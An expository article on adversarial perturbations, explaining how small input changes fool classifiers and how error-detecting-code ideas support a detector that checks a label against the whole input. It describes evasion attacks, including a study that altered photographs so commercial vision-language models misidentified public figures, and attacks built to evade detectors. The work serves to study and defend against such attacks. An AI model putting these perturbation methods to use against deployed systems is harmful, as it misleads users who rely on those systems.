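# Detecting adversarial perturbations with redundancy and error-detecting codes

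## Adversarial perturbations and error-detecting codes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. Neural networks can be fooled by such changes even when a person can see or hear no difference. Communication engineers have long handled a related problem, corrupted messages, by sending more symbols than the message needs and having the receiver check that they agree. Several research groups have tried to adapt this method to classifiers, so that a system rejects an altered input instead of mislabelling it.

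A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The network turns these 784 numbers into ten outputs, one for each digit. The outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so users can treat them as probabilities. The digit with the largest output becomes the image's label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to a valid one but receives a different, wrong label. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls altering a trained model's inputs in this way an "evasion attack", as opposed to tampering with the model's training.

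### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition. Write N for the number of values in the input and w for the perturbation, the list of N amounts that the attacker adds to them. A norm is a rule that turns such a list into a single size. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max(|w₁|, …, |w_N|). An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.1 may alter every pixel, but none by more than 0.1.

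The l2 and l-infinity norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 0.1 in l-infinity but √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 in l2. A guarantee against all changes up to a given l2 size therefore does not cover all changes up to the same l-infinity size. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), work on proving classifiers robust mostly uses l-infinity. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

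These attacks are more than ten years old and still work. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested them on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. Without access to the models' internals, they altered photographs of ten public figures, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range. Four models failed to identify the person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases. Attempts to make the models name a particular other person succeeded in 22 to 54 per cent of cases. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a defender who wants to prevent wrong answers of any kind.

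### What a detector can get wrong

A detector lets the system reject an input instead of labeling it. Depending on the setting, a person may then look at the rejected input, or the system may ask for a new photograph. Many detectors compute a consistency score, which measures how badly an input fits the label it was given, and reject the input when the score exceeds a threshold.

The detector can raise a false alarm by rejecting an unaltered input, or miss an attack by accepting an attacked input with its wrong label. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more unaltered inputs, so neither error rate means much without the other. A detector that rejects every input, for example, misses no attacks. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the detector rejects 1 per cent of unaltered inputs, it will raise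 about a hundred false alarms for every attack.

The miss rate also depends on what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it as well as change the label. NIST classes adaptive attacks as "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and explains that studying such a strong attacker tests the system against the worst case. A low miss rate against attackers unaware of the detector is much weaker evidence that it works than a low miss rate against adaptive attacks.

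NIST also observes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that modern cryptography can offer. Most defences are used because they seemed to work when tried. Error-detecting codes are appealing in large part because they do come with proofs.

### How codes detect and correct errors

The theory began with relay failures at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, reports that two relay computers with 8,900 relays between them had two or three relay failures a day. The machines checked themselves, so these failures did not introduce undetected errors. But the computers ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected failure often halted the computation. Hamming wanted machines that could also correct the error and continue.

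Detecting and repairing errors both require redundancy, which Hamming measures as the number of binary digits sent divided by the smallest number that could carry the same information. The smallest useful addition is a parity check, one extra bit that makes the number of 1s even. Blaum (2019), in *A Short Course on Error-Correcting Codes*, gives the example of 0100, which becomes 01001. If one bit flips, the receiver detects an error from the odd number of 1s but cannot locate it. If two bits flip, the number of 1s is even again and the error goes undetected.

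A code is a set of bit strings of equal length, called codewords. A receiver detects an error when it gets a string outside this set. One of Hamming's codes uses seven-bit strings, with four bits for the message and three for checks. Only 16 of the 128 possible strings are codewords, so receiving any of the other 112 means that the channel has corrupted the message.

A code can tolerate more corruption when its codewords are farther apart. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. It corresponds to a third measure of image changes, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each changed. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of its codewords. Three rules follow from d and the triangle inequality, which states that going from one string to another through a third is never shorter than going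 directly.

Turning one codeword into another takes at least d flips, so a receiver that only checks whether the received string is a codeword detects any pattern of 1 to d − 1 errors.

If the minimum distance between codewords is d, a receiver that picks the nearest codeword corrects up to e errors, where e is (d − 1)/2 rounded down. Spheres of radius e around the codewords don't overlap, because two codewords whose spheres shared a string would be at most 2e apart, which is less than d. So a string with e errors or fewer lies only in the sphere around the transmitted codeword. No decoder can guarantee to correct more errors, because flipping e + 1 of the bits in which two codewords at distance d differ turns the first into a string at least as close to the second.

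A receiver can correct up to t errors and detect up to s errors, where s is at least t, if t + s is less than the code's minimum distance d. It accepts the nearest codeword if that codeword is within t flips of the received string, and otherwise rejects the string. If it accepted a false codeword after s or fewer errors, the received string would be within s flips of the true codeword and within t flips of the false one. The two codewords would then be at most s + t flips apart, which is impossible because s + t is less than d. Blaum proves the rule this way, and *Reliability on QR codes and Reed-Solomon codes* (2024) adds the converse, that a code with a minimum distance of t + s or less cannot guarantee both correction and detection at these levels.

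The five-bit repetition code shows all three rules at work. It has two codewords, 00000 for the message 0 and 11111 for the message 1, so d = 5. The receiver can choose t = 0 and s = 4, or t = 1 and s = 3, or t = 2 and s = 2; Hamming lists the same three uses for any code of minimum distance 5. Suppose that the sender transmits 00000. The receiver's verdict depends only on how many bits flip:

| Bits flipped | Detect only (t = 0) | Correct one (t = 1) | Correct two (t = 2) |
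|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | reject | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | reject | reject | 0 |
| 3 | reject | reject | 1 (wrong) |
| 4 | reject | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| 5 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |

Two terms from this table also apply to classifiers. The correction radius is the perturbation size below which the classifier always outputs the right label. The detection radius is the size below which it always either outputs the right label or rejects the input. With the same five bits, a receiver can correct up to two errors, or detect up to four if it doesn't try to correct any. The detection radius is about twice the correction radius, which is the main reason to want a classifier that can reject inputs.

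The detect-only receiver can detect more errors, but it also rejects 01000, which is most plausibly a 0. A classifier could not work this way, because every photograph or recording contains some noise and it would have to reject nearly every input. It has to tolerate some deviation, and by the rule for combining correction and detection, whatever deviation it tolerates reduces the detection radius by the same amount.

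### The classifier as a receiver

*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019) compares classification to decoding a message sent over a channel, and the same group at the University of Iowa developed the comparison further later that year. In their example, voice recognition, the state of the world is the sentence someone speaks, which corresponds to the message. The signal is the sound wave that carries the sentence. The channel is everything that happens to the wave before the computer has it as a list of numbers, including distortion, random noise and an attacker's changes. The decoder is the classifier, which has to recover the sentence from what arrived.

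A receiver can check a decoded message by encoding it again and comparing the result with the signal it received. *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking labels in the same way, by working out what an input with the given label should look like and treating the actual input as suspicious if it is far from that. The paper also adapts the idea of minimum distance, assuming that any two clean signals with different labels are at least 2r₀ apart in the l2 norm, for some r₀ > 0. A clean signal is a noise-free input that belongs to a class (the Iowa papers call it a codeword, although it is a list of real numbers and not a string of bits). In the voice example, the assumption means that different sentences must sound different.

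The analogy is weak in two places.

A communication engineer chooses the codewords and can space them as widely as the available resources allow. But physical laws fix what a spoken sentence sounds like, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, so the distance 2r₀ has to be measured and may turn out to be small. Each label also has many possible signals, because the same sentence sounds different with another pitch, accent, dialect, loudness or mood. Yi and colleagues regard this as the most important difference between the two systems. All the clean signals that share a label form its class set, so encoding the label again no longer has one answer. The detector has to search the class set for the member nearest to the input, and for that it needs a good model of everything the class can look like.

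The other weakness is in the channel, where an opponent chooses the noise. Coding theory has two models of noise: Claude Shannon's, in which errors occur at random, and Hamming's, in which they may fall in the worst possible places. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, call the two "not interchangeable" because a few rare patterns of errors can defeat a code that nearly always survives the same number of random errors. The repetition code is a simple example. If each bit flips with probability 0.1, three or more of the five copies flip in less than one in a hundred transmissions, so a majority vote is nearly always right, but an opponent who can flip any three copies can make it wrong every time.

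The gap between random and adversarial errors persists even for the best possible codes. Guruswami and Smith (2010), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, compare the two cases by rate, the share of the transmitted bits that carries the message. A positive rate is achievable when random noise flips a quarter of the bits, but the achievable rate approaches zero as the strings grow longer if an opponent can choose which quarter to flip. This loss matters less in classification than in telecommunications, since ten labels need only four bits and the input has hundreds of numbers. Guruswami and Smith explain that a sender and receiver who share a secret can recover the rates for random noise by scrambling the message so that the opponent doesn't know which bits to flip. A more serious problem for a classifier is that it can't use this remedy, because its inputs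 come from nature rather than from a sender with whom it could share a secret.

The three distance rules assume only that there are not too many errors, so they hold whether the errors arise by chance or are chosen by an informed attacker. Any check that relies on the usual statistics of the noise fails against such an attacker. Yi and colleagues cite receivers that test whether the noise looks typical for the channel, and others that test only whether it stays within a sphere of fixed size. Only the sphere test has a counterpart in the distance rules, and it helps a classifier only if the classes are far enough apart.

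The Iowa group attributes classifiers' fragility to the information they discard, and proposes checking each label against the whole input. Others give each class a long codeword as its target output, so the system can reject outputs that match no codeword. A third group expects neither method to help much, because it holds that detecting perturbed inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

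## The case that classifiers are fragile because they discard information

Image and speech classifiers can stay accurate under heavy random noise, yet a much smaller perturbation changes the label if an attacker chooses it well. Yi and colleagues attribute both properties to feature compression. In their model, a function h reduces the N input values to M features, where M is much smaller than N, and a second function picks the label from those features alone. An attacker can therefore change the label by changing the M features, without making the input resemble another class.

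The five-bit repetition code has the same weakness if the receiver reads only the first copy. An opponent can then cause an error by flipping that one bit, even though the other four copies are still correct.

Compression is useful in a classifier because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, and much of what remains in an input, such as a speaker's pitch, has nothing to do with the label. Xie and colleagues argue that a classifier must be insensitive to as many of these irrelevant features as possible to work well on new inputs. Some compression also follows from the design, since an MNIST network turns 784 pixels into ten outputs. Yi and colleagues conclude that fragility is an "unavoidable consequence" of feature compression, and support this with two theorems, one for linear features and one for nonlinear.

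### Random linear compression

In Theorem 1, each feature is a weighted sum of all N entries of the input. In matrix notation, h(y) = Ay, where A is an M × N matrix with one row for each feature. The weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Let x be an input from class 1, and let c be the nearest clean signal of the class the attacker wants, at distance D from x. Each class tolerates noise of size up to r, so the classifier outputs a class's label if the input's features match those of any point within r of that class's clean signal.

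Suppose r is zero. The attacker needs a perturbation w that gives x + w the same features as c, so Aw = A(c − x). Adding the whole difference c − x would work, but it would turn the input into c, a real member of the other class, and most of the change would not affect the features. The difference splits into two perpendicular parts. One lies in the row space of A, which contains every weighted sum of A's rows. The other is perpendicular to all the rows, so it changes no feature. The attacker therefore adds only the first part, which is the projection of c − x onto the row space. This is the smallest perturbation that produces the same features as c, because any other equals the projection plus a perpendicular part, which adds length.

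The row space has M dimensions out of N, and random rows favour no direction. On average the projection therefore keeps a share M/N of the squared length of c − x, which makes its length about √(M/N) · D. The noise tolerance saves the attacker a further r, because the features only have to match those of some point within r of c. The cheapest targeted attack has a size of about

√(M/N) · D − r.

Random noise is much less efficient than a targeted attack. A noise vector of length l has only about √(M/N) · l of its length in the row space, and the rest doesn't change the features. By Theorem 1, such noise won't produce the attacker's label as long as l is below about D − r · √(N/M), which is exactly √(N/M) times the size of the targeted attack. If x is itself a clean signal, the input also keeps its correct label for l below about r · √(N/M). These results hold with high probability for large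 enough M, up to a factor close to 1.

Take N = 10,000 inputs, M = 100 features, a distance of 20 between the classes and r = 1, with the input at its clean signal. The factor √(M/N) is then 0.1:

| Change to the input | Size | Part that affects the features | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the signal with one from the other class | 20 | about 2 | wrong |
| Cheapest targeted attack | about 1 | about 1 | wrong |
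| Random noise | just under 10 | just under 1 | right |

An attack of size 1 or so succeeds, even though random noise of size nearly 10 does not. The attack size needed depends on the random weights. With 100 features, the projected distance of 2 typically varies by about 7 per cent from one matrix to another, so the required size is between roughly 0.85 and 1.15.

The formula is meaningful only if r is below √(M/N) · D, which is 2 in this example. Otherwise it gives zero or a negative number. The features of the unaltered signal then match those of a point that the other class accepts, so the classifier confuses the two without any attack. The classifier can separate all noisy inputs of the two classes only if r is at most half of √(M/N) · D, and the example is exactly at that limit.

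Yi and colleagues concede that linear compression may not be a reasonable model of practical systems. The random choice of the weights is a bigger problem for their argument. Suppose there are two classes with one clean signal each, and the classifier computes a single feature, the input's position along the straight line between the two signals. This feature is enough to find the nearer signal. The difference between the classes lies entirely in the row space, so projecting it does not give the attacker a smaller perturbation. Compressing 10,000 numbers into one therefore does not reduce robustness in this case. The loss of robustness in Theorem 1 occurs because random features preserve little of the difference between the classes, which a small M does not by itself imply.

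### Nonlinear features

Theorem 2 drops the assumptions of linearity and randomness and requires only that h be differentiable at x. As the size of a perturbation approaches zero, the largest change it can cause in the features is at least √(N/M) times the average change caused by perturbations of the same size in random directions.

The proof approximates a differentiable function near x as linear, using its matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. An attacker uses the direction that the Jacobian stretches most. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over N perpendicular directions. At most M of these affect the output, and the Jacobian stretches none of them more than the attacker's direction, so a random perturbation of the same size has an average effect at most √(M/N) times the attacker's. For 784 pixels and ten outputs, the attacker's advantage is at least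 √78.4, or about 8.9.

The theorem covers only vanishingly small perturbations, so this number does not mean that attacks on labels are 8.9 times smaller than harmful random noise. A successful attack has to move the input some distance, and the Jacobian may change along the way. The theorem also concerns features, not how far the input is from the point where the label changes, so it holds for classifiers with a wide safety margin as well as for fragile ones. For example, a classifier could compute the distance from the input to each of the ten class sets and pick the smallest. It would also reduce 784 numbers to ten, and it would have the same factor of at least 8.9 wherever these distances are differentiable. Yet no perturbation of a clean signal smaller than half the distance between the class sets could make it choose the wrong label.

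The Iowa group later made a similar point about its own comparison. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that a gap between random and worst-case noise can't explain the fragility of neural networks, because almost every classifier has one, including the best possible. With the numbers from Theorem 1, two clean signals are 20 apart in 10,000 dimensions. A chosen perturbation of just over 10 can fool a classifier that picks the nearer signal. The same classifier almost always withstands random noise of size 300, because only about 3 of that lies along the line between the signals. Its gap between random and chosen noise is even wider than the compressed classifier's, but it is less fragile because fooling it takes an attack of size 10 rather than 1.

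### Networks compared with the best possible classifier

Gao and colleagues therefore compare networks with a minimum-distance classifier, which gives each input the label of the nearest known signal. Their main result is that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√N of the minimum-distance classifier's. The International Conference on Learning Representations accepted the paper for 2026 (University of Iowa, 2026).

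The simplest case has N classes with one training signal each. Every signal is a list of N random Gaussian numbers, so any two are at least about √(2N) apart, and the minimum-distance classifier withstands every perturbation up to about half that size. The paper compares this classifier with a linear network, whose layers only form weighted sums. It assumes that on every training signal the network outputs exactly 1 for the right class and exactly 0 for all others. With high probability, some perturbation whose size doesn't grow with N then changes the network's label. For N = 10,000, the minimum-distance classifier withstands perturbations of up to about 70, while a perturbation of a few units can change the network's label.

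The weights for one class must give 0 on the other N − 1 signals, so they are perpendicular to all of them. They respond only to the part of the class's own signal that no combination of the other signals can reproduce. In N dimensions, N − 1 random signals leave one direction that they cannot reproduce, so this remainder has the size of a single Gaussian number, about 1, while the whole signal has a length of about √N. To change the label, the attacker therefore only has to cancel this remainder and add a similarly small amount for another class. The proof tracks these quantities with a QR decomposition, which rewrites the signals one after another as sums of perpendicular components.

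Another theorem extends the argument to 2^N signals in only two classes. Each signal is a sum of N random vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, and the label is the sign of the last vector. The network has to output this sign regardless of the other N − 1 signs, so its weights respond only to the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all the others. A perturbation of constant size again fools the network, even though the distance between the classes grows in proportion to √N.

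"Compression" has changed its meaning since 2019. In the case with N classes, the network has as many outputs as inputs, and the theorem for deeper networks assumes hidden layers at least as wide as the input, so M is never less than N. Compression now refers to a small cosine of the angle between the direction to which the network responds and the direction from one class to the other. This definition handles the case of the single well-chosen feature, which has a cosine of 1 and loses no robustness. But it also brings the hypothesis close to restating the problem. For a linear network whose boundary lies midway between two signals, the cosine equals the size of the smallest successful perturbation divided by half the distance between the signals. It remains to explain why training would produce small cosines, and for this the theorems assume exact outputs, although a classifier only needs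 the right output to be the largest. Gao and colleagues defend the stricter condition on the grounds that it makes the analysis possible and that its predictions match trained networks.

Their own experiments support this only in part. They trained linear networks with 12 inputs and 3,000 hidden units on the kind of data with 2^N signals, after multiplying all the random vectors except the last by five. Of 50 networks, 20 classified every training signal correctly, and in 18 of these the weights pointed in roughly the direction the theory predicts. For those 18, the predicted robustness averaged 0.33 of the minimum-distance classifier's, and the measured cosine averaged 0.36. In a separate set of ten runs, one network also had perfect accuracy but very different weights. The theory predicted a robustness of 0.07 for it, but its measured cosine was 0.78. A network can evidently fit the data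 perfectly without reaching the fragile solution, although most of the perfectly accurate networks did reach it.

For nonlinear networks the prediction comes from comparing two routes. Along the straight line from an image to one of another class, each step changes the network's preference between the two labels only in proportion to the cosine. An attacker follows the steepest direction and gets the full effect of every step. If the steepness is similar along both routes, the attack should be shorter than the straight line by the average cosine. The tests on nonlinear networks gave these results:

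| Test | Inputs attacked | Cheapest attack found, compared with the reference distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 17 inputs | 20 signals | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| MNIST, a 7 changed into a 1 | 5 images | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.28 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, one dog breed changed into another | 4 photographs | about 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

The reference distance for images is half the distance to an image of the other class. On MNIST, the researchers made that image themselves by blanking out part of the upper stroke of each 7 until the network labelled it 1. Two of the five attacks needed about 80 per cent of the reference distance, so the network was hardly fragile in those cases, and all five needed far more than 1/√784, or about 4 per cent. For one digit, the prediction was 0.35 but the attack found needed 0.82. Gao and colleagues note that their attack method doesn't necessarily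 find the smallest perturbation.

The network Inception-ResNet-v2 was severely fragile on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Perturbations of size 5.8 made it label English springers as Afghan hounds, although the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds were 161 to 198 away. The ratio of these distances probably exaggerates how far the network falls short of the best possible classifier. Photographs of dogs also differ in pose and background, so the nearest hound in the collection is much farther away than the nearest picture that a person would call a hound. The MNIST test avoided this problem by using artificial digits.

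Nine natural images are a narrow basis for a claim about the "root cause", and the paper lists more general data, architectures and training methods as future work. A short version from the same group has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

### Non-robust features

The best-known rival explanation is that the cause lies in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it remains correlated after the worst allowed perturbation. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so the network learns every useful feature, including faint patterns that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse. In this view, a classifier is fragile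 because it uses too many of the available signals, whereas the Iowa group holds that it uses too few.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their view with two experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. To make images with mainly robust features, they used a network that had been trained on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. For every training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last hidden layer as the training image did. An ordinary network trained on these new images was considerably robust. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, training on them gave good accuracy but almost no robustness.

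The other experiment used deliberately wrong labels. The researchers picked a target class for each photograph, perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network gave it the target label, and stored it under that label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs well. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about their target classes.

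This result is compatible with the compression hypothesis. In Theorem 1 the smallest attack is the projection of the difference between two classes, so it also contains a small but real part of the target class, from which another classifier could learn. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that a "non-robust" feature may be a compressed part of a robust one, and that removing it from the data could take away something a robust classifier needs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that are entangled with the patterns behind robust features, while others are independent of robust features and reflect artefacts in the dataset. The independent features fit the Iowa account less well.

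Transfer, the observation that a perturbation made for one network often fools another, is harder to explain by random compression. Suppose a second classifier in the worked example has its own independent random features. Only about a tenth of the attack on the first classifier would fall in the second one's row space, far too little to change its label. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by proposing that networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. The compression hypothesis could explain it in the same way if such networks also compress in similar ways, but then the data are again part of the cause.

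The data can't be the whole cause either. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reused the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build sets of robust and non-robust images. They trained networks on these images in four ways, one with labels and three without, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture. For each method, they divided the accuracy of networks trained on the constructed images by the accuracy of networks trained on natural ones. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust images and 0.31 for non-robust images. Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the robust images had little robustness under other training methods or stronger attacks.

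Gao and colleagues cite the failure of the robust images as evidence for their own theory. The failure does show that cleaning the data is not enough, but it equally supports any explanation in which the network is partly at fault. Ilyas and colleagues had themselves allowed for other causes, and mention adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of one particular trained network. Since there is more than one mechanism, feature compression can be at most one of several causes. Ziqing Lu, a lead author on the ICLR paper, made the milder claim in the university's announcement that fragility "isn't just because of some non-robust features in training data".

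### Whether compression can also help

A year before the Iowa papers, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2018) concluded almost the opposite in *One Bit Matters*, that classifiers are fragile because their features contain too much information. They measure this information by entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe the features. In their theory, ideal features preserve everything the input reveals about the label and have the lowest possible entropy, and anything beyond this minimum is redundancy. Their theorem is that if a classifier's features preserve all the information about the label and adversarial examples exist, the features are redundant.

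They illustrate this with a small network that checks whether two bits are equal and also receives a third, irrelevant bit. They tried nine weight settings for the third bit, and the network failed on at least one input under every setting except the one that suppressed that bit completely. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they retrained networks with growing shares of attacked images, and the estimated entropy of the last layer's features fell as robustness rose. This is only a correlation, since the retraining may have caused both changes separately. The theorem's proof also has a gap. It gives adversarial inputs the features of an unaltered input, which lowers the entropy, but does not establish that the new features still preserve all the information about the label.

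The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different information. Wang and colleagues assume features that keep all the information about the label, while the Iowa hypothesis is that real features lose the repeated evidence that would outweigh a perturbation. A receiver of the repetition code can make both mistakes at once by reading only one of the five copies and letting an irrelevant sixth bit influence its decision.

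Wang and colleagues recommend lossy compression of the inputs, the kind used to shrink image files, and suggest that unusually high complexity could reveal an attack. Their measurements make complexity look like a weak signal for realistic images. On CIFAR-10, images attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method compressed to an average of 741.56 bytes, against 741.36 for unaltered ones. The advice to compress also depends on when the attack takes place. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that perturbations applied after compression do more damage than perturbations of the same nominal size applied to the original pixels.

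Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) report in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* that compressing features can instead improve robustness. They placed a linear compression step in front of a classifier, much as in Theorem 1, but fitted the features to the data. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and the sparse version they favour builds each feature from only a few pixels. An attacker with an l-infinity budget can shift a linear feature by up to the budget times the sum of its absolute weights. Among features of the same l2 length, this sum is smallest when few pixels carry the weight, so leaving out pixels here reduces the attacker's influence.

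Barsbey (2026), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found the reverse for networks with compressible structure, whose weaknesses persisted even under adversarial training. The effect of compression on robustness seems to depend on what it removes and on the norm that limits the attacker. The claim that compression makes fragility unavoidable is therefore too strong, although features that preserve little of the difference between classes do make small attacks possible. The Iowa group's proposed detector doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because its guarantee is based on the distance between classes and would hold even for a classifier that compressed nothing.

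## Checking a label against the whole input, and what this guarantees

Yi and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and add a check after it. The classifier may choose its label from a few features, but the check uses all N numbers in the input. Let y be the input that arrives, with whatever noise and perturbation it contains, and let j be the label that the classifier gives it. The detector then takes three steps:

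1. It searches the class set of j for the clean signal nearest to y.
2. It measures the l2 distance between y and this clean signal. This distance is the consistency score.
3. It rejects the input if the score is greater than a threshold r, and otherwise accepts the label.

In symbols, with X_j for the class set of label j, the score is

d_j(y) = min ‖y − c‖ over all c in X_j.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a handwritten 3 as an 8. The detector searches for the 8 that best matches the picture, adjusting slant, size and line thickness to fit. Even the best match has two closed loops where the 3 has open ones, so some pixels differ strongly and the score is high. If the label had been 3, the search would have found a 3 much like the picture. Xie and colleagues describe the search as denoising because it takes a label and a noisy input and returns a noise-free signal.

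The definition only requires rejection when the score is "abnormally large", but the proof of the guarantee sets the threshold at r, the noise radius within which an ideal classifier still recognises a clean signal.

### Similar checks in communication receivers

Yi and colleagues took the idea from two kinds of receiver. One kind accepts a codeword if it is "jointly typical" with the received signal, meaning that the two differ in the way the channel usually causes. For example, if a channel flips 10 per cent of bits, a received string of 1,000 bits should differ from the transmitted codeword in about 100 places. *A universal, operational theory of unicast multi-user communication with fidelity criteria* (2013) uses a distance test, in which a codeword and a received string are jointly typical if their average difference per symbol is below a fixed limit. The decoder outputs a codeword if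 it is the only one that passes, and otherwise declares an error.

The Iowa detector tests only the class the classifier outputs, so it doesn't check whether another class would pass too. This is safe if r is less than r₀, half the minimum distance between class sets. If an input were within r of two class sets, some of their members would be at most 2r apart, but members of different sets are always at least 2r₀ apart. Yi and colleagues never state this condition, but without it the detector could accept two different labels for the same input.

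The other kind of receiver uses sphere decoding, which *Sparsity-aware sphere decoding* (Barik and Vikalo, 2014) explains in detail. In a wireless system with several antennas, the message is a list of whole numbers, and the channel multiplies it by a known matrix and adds noise. The possible noise-free signals form a regular grid, called a lattice. The receiver searches for lattice points inside a sphere centered on the received signal. It first rewrites the matrix in triangular form so that it can consider the unknown numbers one at a time. One squared term in the distance depends only on the last number. If some value of that number makes the term too large, the receiver drops every candidate with that value. If several candidates remain at the end, it picks the nearest, and if none do, it enlarges the sphere and starts again.

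The Iowa detector instead treats an empty sphere as evidence that the label is wrong. It can't use the same fast search, because the clean signals of a class don't form a lattice. Even for lattices, finding the nearest point is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

Barik and Vikalo choose the size of the sphere from the statistics of the noise, and a designer could choose r in the same way. For example, independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of 10,000 entries has a length of about 1, which typically varies by less than 1 per cent between inputs. A threshold a few per cent above 1 would therefore accept nearly all unaltered inputs. The guarantee against attacks doesn't depend on these statistics.

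### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee is the third part of Theorem 1. Let x be the input before the attack, and let w be a perturbation that makes the classifier give it the wrong label i. Let D be the distance from x to the nearest clean signal of class i. The detector is certain to reject the attacked input y = x + w if

‖w‖ < D − r.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. For any clean signal c of class i,

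D ≤ ‖x − c‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + ‖y − c‖.

The distance from y to c is therefore at least D − ‖w‖, which is greater than r. This bound holds for every clean signal in the class set, including the one nearest to y, so the score is above the threshold. If the attacker will accept any wrong label, D becomes the distance from x to the nearest clean signal of any other class.

The other parts of Theorem 1 hold with high probability over the classifier's random weights. The guarantee for the detector holds without exception, because the weights don't appear in its proof. It also holds in other norms, such as l-infinity, as long as the perturbation, the class distances and the threshold all use the same norm.

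The worked example for Theorem 1 has clean signals 20 apart and r = 1. An attack of size 1 fools the classifier, but detection is certain for attacks smaller than 20 − 1 = 19. The table shows the results of several changes to an input that starts at its clean signal.

| Change to the input | Size | Classifier's label | Score | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | right | 0 | accepts |
| Cheapest targeted attack | about 1 | wrong | about 19.9 | rejects |
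| Random noise | 9 | right | 9 | rejects |
| Move straight towards the other signal | 18 | wrong | 2 | rejects |
| Move straight towards the other signal | 19.5 | wrong | 0.5 | accepts |

The smallest perturbation that fools the classifier only reduces the whole input's distance to the other class from 20 to 19.9. To pass the check as well, the attacker has to change the parts of the input that the classifier ignores, which takes a perturbation of at least 19.

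In the row for random noise, the classifier labels the input correctly, but the detector rejects it because it measures all of the noise. To accept such inputs, a designer would have to raise the threshold to about 9. For an input that starts at its clean signal, detection would then be certain only for perturbations smaller than 11, which is still eleven times the size of the attack that fools the classifier.

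### Detection and correction radii

Theorem 1 sets a separate limit for each input. A limit for all inputs isn't in the paper, but it follows from its assumptions with one more use of the triangle inequality. Assume that the class sets are at least 2r₀ apart and that x lies within r of a clean signal of its own class. Then x is at least 2r₀ − r away from every clean signal of the other classes. Putting this distance in place of D gives a detection radius of

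(2r₀ − r) − r = 2(r₀ − r).

The noise radius counts twice because ordinary noise may already have moved x by r towards the other class, and the detector accepts anything within r of that class. The rule for codes, t + s < d, has the same form, with tolerance t = r, total error s = r + ‖w‖, and minimum distance d = 2r₀.

Now suppose the system tries to correct the label by choosing the class set nearest to y. The distance from y to the correct class set is at most r + ‖w‖, and the distance to any other is at least 2r₀ − r − ‖w‖. The correct set is therefore certain to be nearest if ‖w‖ is below r₀ − r, which is the correction radius. The detection radius is exactly twice as large, just as the five-bit repetition code can detect up to four errors and correct up to two.

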